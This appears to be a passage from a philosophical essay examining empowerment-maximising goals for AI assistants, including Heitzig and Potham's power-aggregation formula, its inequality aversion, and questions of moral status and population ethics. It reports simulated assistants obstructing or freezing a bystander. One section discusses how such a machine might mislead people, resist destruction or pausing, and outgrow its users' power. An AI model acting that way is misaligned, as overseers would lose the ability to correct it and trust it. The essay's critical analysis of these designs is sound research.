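| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

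The choice of goal made a statistically significant difference when the assistant could move any box, but not when it could move only the boxes next to it.

These percentages measure how often the bystander lost something, not how much. An assistant that helped him as often as it hurt him would score about 50%, so the results for assistants that could only push or pull are weak evidence of systematic harm. But in layouts with especially large losses, the researchers found recognisable forms of obstruction. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited in it until the user came along. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever he tried to move near the user.

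In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him never benefited the user. He would have been just as stuck without an assistant. The definition still counts this as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free him. By the same standard, A disempowers B by leaving her locked in, since turning the key at random would sometimes let her out. Someone who thinks failing to help is not as bad as doing harm would want a baseline other than random action.

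The researchers suggest an explanation for the gap between the two goals, though they did not test it. For an assistant steering the user towards a particular cell, the bystander's movements are noise that it can remove by freezing him. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has less to gain from freezing him, because it already assumes that he moves at random when it calculates her options. The researchers also think an assistant that can move any box has so many ways to help the user that it is less likely to hurt the bystander in the process.

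If this is right, a simplification in the calculation may have protected the bystander. Salge, Glackin and Polani found in 2013 that an unpredictable stranger reduces an agent's empowerment. A frozen bystander is easier to predict, so an assistant that took this into account would seem to have a reason to freeze him, as long as he wasn't blocking the way.

### Adding the bystander to the goal

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's goal. In 2020, Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed adding several agents' empowerment together to improve coordination. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this joint goal on 110 further layouts, in which an agent had to fetch a key before its goal counted. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. That is a far higher share than in the random layouts,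 so the two people's interests evidently clashed here.

In those 106 layouts, the joint goal raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached his goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly less often. Some of the success she lost may have come at his expense, so this is not necessarily a fault. The researchers leave open whether the trade-off is worthwhile. They gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that the experiment does not settle whom to put first. They add that with many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic.

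Equal weights do not ensure a fair result either. Ruth and Omar's combined empowerment is 3 bits whether Ruth keeps the only remote control or they follow their agreement, so an assistant that maximised the total would have no reason to prefer the agreement.

### Extra weight for people with few options

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that does distinguish these cases. Let I be one person's power in bits, which depends on how many goals she can attain and how reliably. The power of the whole group is then

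P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone in the group. The number ξ (xi) is greater than zero, and a larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1 the arithmetic is simple. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so she adds 1/k to the sum. A person with one option adds 1, whereas a person with a hundred adds only 0.01. Since P rises as the sum falls, there is far more to gain by helping the person with one option.

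In the case of the key, let each cell that someone can reach be one attainable goal. While the door is locked, A has eight and B has four:

P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 1.42.

With the door open, A has seven and B has sixteen:

P = −log₂(1/7 + 1/16) ≈ 2.28.

Anyone who maximised P would therefore open the door. They would not shut A in a cupboard to give B a seventeenth cell, because that would leave A with one option and P would fall to −0.08. If A cared only about B's empowerment, she would shut herself in the cupboard.

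In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options one person must gain to make up for another's loss when ξ = 1. If someone with 100 options loses one, another person with 100 must gain two, or someone with 200 must gain five.

An assistant using this weighting would usually divide money or materials equally between two people. The exception is a resource that does little good until someone has a lot of it. Suppose two people are stranded on separate islands and there is enough wood for one boat. Half a boat is no use to either of them, so an assistant that maximised P would give all the wood to one person. If their situations were otherwise the same, the formula would give it no reason to prefer either person, so it could choose at random.

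The person with the fewest options is not always the worst off. After A opens the door, B has more than twice as many cells as A. If B then develops her painful illness, A still has the stronger claim to the next extra cell.

### Where the aversion to inequality comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms, several of which would suit almost any way of combining people's power. For example, the combined measure P may depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and it must rise whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any. A person who has the same power in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher. These and similar axioms imply that one can apply some function f to each person's power and add up the results.

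Another axiom, which concerns delay, says that the order in which P ranks situations must not change if everyone's capability to reach every goal shrinks in the same proportion. Such a shrinkage takes the same number of bits from everyone, and the order stays the same only if f(I) has the form 2^(ξI), I, or −2^(−ξI). With ξ = 1, using 2^I means counting everybody's options, and using I means adding up their bits, as the joint goal did. The table compares a group in which one person has sixteen options and the other has one with a group in which each has four.

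| Rule | 16 options and 1 option | 4 options each | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the options | 17 | 8 | The unequal group |
| Add up the bits | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| P with ξ = 1 | −0.09 | 1 | The equal group |

All three rules include everybody, treat people alike and use the same measure of individual power. To choose between them, Heitzig and Potham borrow a principle that the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton applied to income. Applied to power, it requires that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise P, provided that the giver does not end up with less than the receiver. As an alternative, they require that some losses to one person be so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Either requirement rules out both adding up options and adding up bits. Another axiom, that including a person with unlimited power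 must leave P unchanged, also rules them out, because such a person would make either total infinite.

The aversion to inequality is therefore a moral premise that Heitzig and Potham add to their measure of power. They are open about this, writing in 2025 that they do not want the robot to concentrate power in the hands of a few. Someone who believed that options are best left to the ambitious could keep the measure of individual power and simply add up people's options without making a mathematical mistake.

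The premise is also stronger than it may seem. Suppose a woman has 1,024 options and a man has one. If she gives up 1,022 options so that he can gain one, they have two each, the sum falls from 1.001 to 1, and P rises slightly. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

Critics of equality often object that we could achieve it by destroying whatever the better off have. *Friday Philosophy*, the Mises Institute's book review column, states this "leveling down" objection about wealth and income. The objection does not apply to P, which falls whenever somebody loses power and nobody gains any. Derek Parfit distinguished this kind of view, which gives priority to the worse off, from valuing equality for its own sake. But a woman who has lost 1,022 options so that somebody else could gain one may still object to P.

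### A person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham defend their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have control over at least something. They show that the formula can protect a person's last choice between two options. Suppose she and k other people have 1 bit each. Together they add (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) to the sum. If she loses her bit, she alone adds 2⁰ = 1, and the others still add something above zero however powerful they become. Their gains therefore cannot make up for her loss if

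(k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1, which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protects her against one other person, no matter how much that person would gain, but not against two. If taking away her last choice gave each of them five options instead of two, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so an assistant that maximised P would do it. A right would normally hold however many people would benefit from breaking it.

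A larger ξ prevents the gains of more people from outweighing the loss of her last choice. With ξ = 20, it takes more than about a million others to outweigh it. But the same setting affects every other decision too. One person with 1 bit has about as much weight as a million people with 2 bits each, so an assistant would do almost anything for whoever had the least power. That is close to John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, which many people find attractive for designing a society's basic institutions. It would not suit a hospital, where nearly all the staff might have to attend to the one patient with the fewest options, even if they could do very little for her.

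### Taking turns

P describes a group at one moment, so the assistant also needs a way to combine moments when deciding what to do. Heitzig and Potham calculate P at each step and then aggregate the results over time. This order matters for fairness. Suppose two sisters run a farm together. Under one arrangement, the elder has eight options every year and the younger has two. Under another, they swap places each January. P is about 0.68 every year in both cases, so an assistant using this method would be indifferent between the arrangements, although the younger sister would surely prefer the second.

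Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the assistant first works out each person's power across her whole life and then combines the results for everyone. With a strong enough aversion to inequality, this method favours taking turns. They say it is more popular in the philosophy of welfare, but they chose their own method mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to compare the power of different generations.

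### What a machine would do with this goal

Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine pursuing a long-term version of P would do some things people might not welcome. It might mislead people about one another, as it did with the neighbours and their driveway. It would also have a reason to protect itself, because if people rely on it, destroying it reduces their power permanently, while pausing it does so only temporarily. They therefore expect it to let people pause it in most cases but to prevent them from destroying it. It might also resist being paused if it considered its help valuable enough or expected people to pause it very often.

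The machine could also become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to. In the paper's example, it does research and tells a person everything it finds, but only the machine can understand some of the findings. Since the sum includes only people, the machine's growing advantage does not lower P.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase people's aggregate power. But this assumes that P is the right thing to increase, and someone who objected to being deceived or overruled would dispute that. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage deception by penalising the machine for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the machine predicts. They also call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

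The only experiment they report, from 2025, involved one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but because the experiment included only one person, the robot never had to weigh one person's options against another's.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a more modest use for the measure, as a limit on an assistant that serves one user. The assistant could help her in any way it did not expect to reduce the group's long-run power. The manager's scheduling assistant would then have to leave some rooms free if her colleagues' loss outweighed her gain. This seems more practical than asking every assistant to serve everybody equally. However, they warn that an assistant may sometimes be unable to follow such a rule. In a severe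 drought, for instance, everyone might end up with fewer options whatever the assistant did.

### Whether there is a fixed amount of liberty

In the key example, opening the door raises the two people's total empowerment from 5 bits to 6.81. The philosopher Hillel Steiner held that total liberty cannot grow in this way, because it is constant within a society and one person can gain it only if others lose it. A passage from his work in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's act makes it impossible.

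*Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) summarises how Steiner connected freedom to possession. To be free to do something, I must have control of the physical things that doing it requires. If I lack that control, somebody else has it, so if other people are free to use those things, I am not. When Ruth has the only remote, she has the freedom Omar lacks to choose the temperature. In a note to *How Free* (1983), Steiner finds a hint of the same idea in Karl Marx's remark that freedom of the press does exist in a country with censorship, but the censor has it.

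Steiner's measure differs from empowerment mostly in what it counts. Garnett (2022) describes Steiner as one of several philosophers who think a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. Steiner counts control of things, and two people cannot both have sole control of the same cell. Empowerment counts a cell for everyone who could reach it, so once the door is open, the same cell can count for both A and B. Ruth and Omar's agreement also raises their total empowerment, from about 1.56 bits while they fight over the heater to 3 bits, though the heater and the remotes stay the same.

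Even as a claim about liberty, it is hard to believe that the total stays constant. If Ruth throws the only remote into a river, she loses the freedom to choose the temperature and Omar doesn't gain it. Steiner could reply that the freedom to use the remote's material has passed to whoever controls the riverbed, but this saves the principle only by making it irrelevant to anyone who wants to change the temperature.

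If the total amount of liberty were constant, a rule to increase it would be pointless, and the only question would be how to share it. Steiner favoured equal shares, and *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit* ("The Right to Equal Original Freedom"; Berblinger, 2000) examines his theory of justice. A right to equal freedom does not follow from the claim that total liberty is constant, since one tyrant could hold all of it. Steiner, like Heitzig and Potham, therefore needs a moral premise about distribution.

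*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that the abolition of slavery in the United States increased the freedom of the enslaved but reduced that of their owners, who could no longer force people to work or beat them without the law intervening. The essay argues that we have no unit for subtracting one from the other. It borrows the philosopher Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania, where people had few traffic lights to stop them but could not vote freely. If we counted how often each restriction stops somebody from doing something, London might well rank as the less free of the two.

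Bits do provide a unit, and P gives the right answer about slavery by a wide margin, because the enslaved people had so few options and their owners had so many. But P still counts an owner's lost power to whip somebody as a loss, though a very small one. The loss can be much larger when the person who wants to hurt others has few options himself. A bedridden man might have only one choice left, whether to press a button that gives his carer a painful electric shock. He has 1 bit, and taking the button away would leave him with none. With ξ = 1, an assistant that maximised P would let him keep the button, however many options the carer would gain if it were removed.

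## Which beings count when options are what matters

An assistant can weigh the bedridden man against his carer only if its sum includes both of them. Heitzig and Potham sum over a fixed set of people. They concede that deciding who counts as human is likely to cause difficulties on a very large scale, as it does in theories of welfare. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell asks whether a machine that empowers others would include animals, aliens, the dead, fictional beings or the earth. He answers "Maybe yes", depending on how broadly the machine recognises agents. He suggests defining agents as systems whose actions have a high channel capacity to future states of the world, which would mean that the quantity a helper promotes also determines whom it helps.

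### From a newborn to a thermostat

The main rival to this view is that a being counts if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. The table compares the two views in seven cases, using the simple assumption that if options are what matters, a being counts in proportion to its bits of empowerment.

| Being | If options are what matters | If sentience is what matters |
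|---|---|---|
| A newborn | Counts for very little now, but for a great deal over twenty years | Counts, since she can be hungry, soothed or in pain |
| A woman with advanced dementia | Counts for less each year | Counts as long as she can be content or frightened |
| A conscious patient who can't move at all | Does not count | Counts |
| A hen in a cage | Counts for a little | Counts, to a degree that depends on what hens feel |
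| A thermostat | Counts for a little | Does not count |
| A company | Counts for more than any of its customers | Does not count, though its staff and customers do |
| A capable machine that feels nothing | May count for more than any person | Does not count |

Cannell writes elsewhere that a newborn's options concern things like controlling her flailing limbs, making sounds and moving her head. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported that babies less than three days old changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their own mother instead of another woman. A choice between two voices gives a baby 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a thermostat has if it can turn a heater on or off and register the difference. Over twenty years the baby has far more empowerment than the thermostat. But if that longer horizon is what counts, a baby with a fatal illness who will live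 for a month counts for almost nothing beside a healthy one, even though both cry when they are hungry.

Well into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns after giving them a drug that stopped them from moving but little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain. Research on babies' reactions to surgery helped to change this by showing that operations probably hurt them, not that they could do more than anyone had thought.

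In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known, although she lost her place in every book and painted much the same picture each time. Nobody could restore most of her options, so a helper who measured options in bits would do better to spend the afternoon with someone else, even though the helper could make Margo's afternoon pleasant or frightening.

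Some paralysed people can do a lot with very little movement. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who could move little but his left eyelid after a stroke, dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. But a conscious patient who can't even blink has an empowerment score of zero, the same as a corpse.

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that a man whose doctors had thought him unaware could answer yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining playing tennis for one answer and walking around a familiar place for the other. If the researchers then told him what they had understood, the scanner gave him 1 bit of empowerment. But it would be very odd to think that he began to matter morally only when the scanner was turned on.

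A defender could count imagining tennis as an action and the mental picture as something the man perceives, which would mean he had plenty of options all along. This revision is reasonable and gives the right answer about him. But a chess program that stores positions in memory and reads them back also acts on itself and registers the result. To explain why the man's inner options matter and the program's don't, the defender would probably have to mention that the man is conscious.

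The hen's cage is bad on both views, since it stops her from walking about and makes her life worse. But the views may imply different improvements. Hens about to lay will push through heavily weighted doors to reach a nest box, but in a count of outcomes the nest is only one more place to sit, so a larger cage without one could easily score higher.

Cannell counts corporations as agents, which is a problem for anyone who takes his definition literally. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure a group's collective power by the goals its members could reach together. A supermarket chain can do more things than any of its shoppers. If it goes bankrupt, its staff lose their jobs and some customers have to drive further for milk. It is hard to believe that the chain itself is another victim, with a greater loss than theirs.

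### Weighting agency by the evidence for it

One response to such cases is to give every agent some weight, but less to those whose agency is in doubt. A commenter under *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023) suggests empowering all agency in the world, "weighted roughly by observational evidence for that agency". The commenter believes that human altruism works in much this way, and that children sometimes feel empathy for lifeless objects because they treat them as agents.

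The example of children seems to support the sentience view at least as well. Suppose a girl cries because her family's robot vacuum cleaner has fallen downstairs. Her father tells her that it can find its way around furniture but can't be hurt, and she stops crying. She still has as much evidence as before that the robot is an agent, in the sense of something that pursues a goal and gets around obstacles. She has changed her mind only about whether it has feelings.

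Evidence of agency can also be stronger for things that matter less. A company publishes its plans and carries them out, while the man in the scanner had shown his doctors no sign of agency for years. Giving him a low weight would have reflected their ignorance. That is reasonable as a policy for allocating scarce help, but he mattered just as much before anyone had the evidence.

The weights would also have to be remarkably precise in a formula that favours those with few options. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's sum includes 1/k for each person who has k options. If it also included thermostats, replacing one that has two settings with one that has four would reduce the sum by

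1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25.

Giving unlimited power to a person who already has a hundred options would reduce it by only 0.01. The thermostat therefore takes priority unless its weight is below 0.04. With a thousand thermostats to replace, the limit falls to 0.00004. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by counting only people. Giving thermostats zero weight because they feel nothing would also avoid it, but sentience would then decide which beings count.

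The essay above that comment values more than empowering agents. It judges actions by whether they give more options "to the highest number of beings", including wildlife, but it ranks the diversity of states in the universe first, ecosystems third and the empowerment of others fourth. It also says that suffering can be beneficial locally, such as in training or at family dinners.

Concern for the diversity of the universe may be a good reason to protect a coral reef, but it is a poor guide to how any particular animal should be treated. Twenty thousand nearly identical hens in a shed add little to that diversity, while a rare parasite that eats its host alive may add a lot.

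### Whether it can suffer

Jeremy Bentham made the sentience-based objection in a footnote in 1789. He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and argued that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), compares a mouse with a stone that a schoolboy kicks along the road. Kicking the stone does it no harm, because nothing the boy does could affect its welfare. The mouse would suffer, so it has an interest in not being kicked. For Singer, a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests to consider.

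Singer's argument applies to options too. If the kick hurts the mouse without laming it, the mouse can run to as many places as before, just as B could still reach sixteen cells when she was ill. A remote-controlled toy that can roll in eight directions has more options than the stone, but kicking it would still harm nobody except perhaps its owner.

Defenders of agency can point out that we can observe what a being does but have to infer what it feels. Nobody knows for certain, for example, whether a bee feels pain. This is a serious practical problem, and it may get worse as machines become better at describing feelings they may not have. But a dentist can count a patient's teeth more easily than she can measure his toothache, and the toothache is still what he needs treated. Being easier to measure doesn't make agency matter more than feeling.

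In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines conscious beings, whom he calls Vulcans, that think, perceive and pursue projects but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, a being can have moral status without feeling good or bad, and having aims of its own may be part of what matters. This supports the options view a little, but because the Vulcans are conscious, the case doesn't show that we owe anything to a machine that experiences nothing.

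Such a machine might still have preferences, in the sense that it reliably steers the world towards some outcomes. Nick Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose that it is harmless and has no conscious experience, and that somebody wants to help it. Someone who promotes options would give it a factory that can make a thousand products, even if paperclips aren't among them, while someone who satisfies preferences would give it paperclips. Someone whose concern is conscious experience would conclude that nothing can benefit the machine.

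Giving the machine paperclips seems better than giving it the factory, since paperclips are at least what it is after, but they may not do it any good. If preferences count without any feeling behind them, we need to define a preference, and a loose enough definition would count a virus as preferring hosts and a forest fire as preferring dry wood. Someone could also manufacture any number of these machines. If a billion were made this week, few people would agree to melt down hospital beds for wire, however strongly the machines "preferred" it.

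The sentience view still leaves something unexplained. When a friend wants her novel published after her death, most of us think her wish deserves some respect, though she will feel nothing when the book appears. If her wish counts anyway, one can ask why the machine's doesn't. The natural answer is that she cared about the book while she was alive, and that nothing ever mattered to the machine. This seems right, but it is hard to say exactly what caring adds to wanting, and the answer will not convince anyone who believes that wanting is enough.

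### Options for a particular form of life

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Steven Byrnes asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and has no idea. The question sounds absurd because money buys options for people. The best reply to the sentience-based objection builds on this point, and is that we should measure a being's options against the life its own kind leads. By that measure, a turtle with clean water, a warm rock and room to swim may lack very little.

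On Cannell's account, empowerment adjusts to different bodies in one respect, because the same motive leads each kind of creature to behave differently. In the exchange about newborns, Cannell's opponent doubted that one general calculation could explain why baby bats flap their arms constantly and baby humans never do. Cannell answered that an agent maximising its options would learn to flap in a bat's body and to flail in a baby's, because those are the movements each body can use.

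To turn this into a measure of how well off a being is, one could divide its empowerment by the amount that is typical of a healthy member of its kind:

relative empowerment = E(this being) / E(a typical member of its kind).

A hen that has 3 bits in a cage and would have 12 in a farmyard scores 0.25. The paralysed patient scores 0 out of a great many bits. This is a large improvement, because she now counts as one of the worst-off people in the hospital, whereas before she did not count as a person at all. But a broken thermostat scores 0 out of 1, so by this measure it is exactly as badly off as she is. The ratio can identify who lacks the options that are normal for their kind, but it gives no reason to care about the patient rather than the thermostat.

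In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum applies her capability approach to animals. She argues that each kind of animal has its own characteristic life, and that justice requires that individual animals have a decent chance to live it. This includes movement, company and play as well as freedom from pain, so Nussbaum can object to a painless but empty life in a cage. However, she extends justice only to animals that are sentient and strive for things, so a thermostat has no claim to it.

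Nussbaum also judges which parts of a characteristic life deserve protection. A tiger's life includes killing gazelles, but she discusses a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope, which let it exercise its hunting instincts without a victim. A gazelle may well give the tiger more options than the ball, since a gazelle can run in more directions. Nussbaum prefers the ball because it spares the gazelle and seems to satisfy the tiger, and both reasons concern welfare. So her version of the reply uses welfare twice, to decide who counts and to decide which capabilities matter. It is a better view of animals than empowerment offers, but it relies little on empowerment.

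Gewirth tried to include animals and small children while keeping agency as the basis of rights. His main argument is that everyone who acts for purposes has equal rights. His Principle of Proportionality adds that beings with only some of an agent's abilities have these rights in proportion to how closely they approach full agency. A three-year-old would have fewer rights to run her own life than an adult, which most parents would accept.

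Proportionality works much less well for pain. A hen may have a hundredth of a person's ability to form and carry out plans, but it doesn't follow that a broken leg hurts her a hundredth as much or deserves a hundredth of the attention. Similarly, Margo's claim to have a toothache treated shouldn't weaken as her illness advances, even though her right to manage her own money reasonably can.

Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson later proposed a different way to extend Gewirth's theory. They argue that we should give beings some protection according to the evidence that they might be agents, because we can never be certain that another being isn't an agent, and treating an agent as a mere thing would be seriously wrong. This resembles the commenter's weighting but has a much better justification. It would have given the man in the scanner some protection before anyone discovered he was aware.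 But it would protect the hen because she might be able to reason about her purposes, when her broken leg seems a good enough reason by itself.

### Dying

Empowerment does better with death. Cannell notes that an agent's empowerment falls to zero as death approaches. Someone who counts options therefore has a reason to save a person who would otherwise die painlessly in her sleep. Epicurus thought that death couldn't harm us because we no longer exist once it has happened. Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that it harms us by taking away the good things we would have had. The options view is close to Nagel's, but it counts everything a person could have done, whether or not it would have been good. It also explains how a painless death could be bad for a hen.

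But if death were bad only because it removes options, it would not be bad for a completely paralysed patient, who has none left. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues reported in 2011 on people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can usually move only their eyes. Of 65 who answered, 47 described themselves as happy. Those who felt worse may have been less likely to take part. Even so, it would be a terrible mistake to infer that such people would lose little by dying because they can do so little.

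Measured over a week, the dying man in the hospice has zero empowerment with or without morphine, because everything he could do leads to the same end. Over the next hour he might have one or two bits of empowerment, but the drug may leave him too drowsy to use them. Maximising his empowerment gives no reason to send for the nurse over either period, unless the pain happens to restrict him more than the morphine would. It would give a reason to choose a treatment that kept him alive for another month in the same pain, because he would have his few options for longer.

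### Creating new agents

A theory on which losing an agent is bad also needs an account of whether adding one is good. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach will probably run into the problems of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be. Their formula gives opposite answers depending on who is included in the sum. With the door open and ξ = 1, A has seven options and B has sixteen. In the table's first row, a child with eight options is born and nobody else's options change. In the second, no child is born and B dies.

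| Event | P if the sum covers only people who are alive | P if it also covers the child before birth and B after death |
|---|---|---|
| The child is born | Falls from 2.28 to 1.60 | Rises from −0.27 to 1.60 |
| B dies | Rises from 2.28 to 2.81 | Falls from 2.28 to −0.19 |

If the sum covers only the living, every birth lowers P because each new person adds to the sum. Every death raises P by removing a person from the sum, and the deaths of people with the fewest options raise it most. An assistant that maximised P on this basis would have a reason to discourage births and let those people die.

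Keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits, the lowest score the measure allows, solves the problem with deaths. Births still count as a loss unless the sum also includes people who don't exist yet. If it does, creating someone with two options reduces the sum by 1/2, as much as giving unlimited power to someone who already has two options. It would then be hard to justify an assistant doing anything other than creating people. The number of people who might be born is also unlimited, so the sum would have no finite value. Heitzig and Potham avoid these problems by fixing the set of people in advance, which is reasonable for a household robot but impossible for an assistant whose decisions affect who is born.

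Cannell expects the answer to depend on whom the machine serves. One that empowered only a few people might try to end reproduction, because children use up resources. He thinks this tendency would weaken if the machine served humanity in general. But he also finds it plausible that such a machine would favour moving people's minds to computers and shrinking the biological population.

If the goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's bits, as in the joint goal for a user and a bystander, adding any agent with at least two options is an improvement. Eleven people with two options each have 11 bits between them, so they would be better than one person with 1,024 options, who has 10 bits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for a similar result about welfare, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a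 smaller one whose lives are excellent. If software agents count too, the owner of a data centre could add more to the total by copying one small program than all parents in history have added by having children.

Theories of welfare have no agreed solution to these problems either, but they can treat some lives as bad enough that it would be better not to start them, because welfare can fall below zero. Empowerment can't fall below zero, and neither can Heitzig and Potham's measure of one person's power. If a breeder hatches a million hens that will be in pain every day of their lives, each hen still counts as a small gain in total empowerment, measured in bits, as long as she can turn round in her cage.
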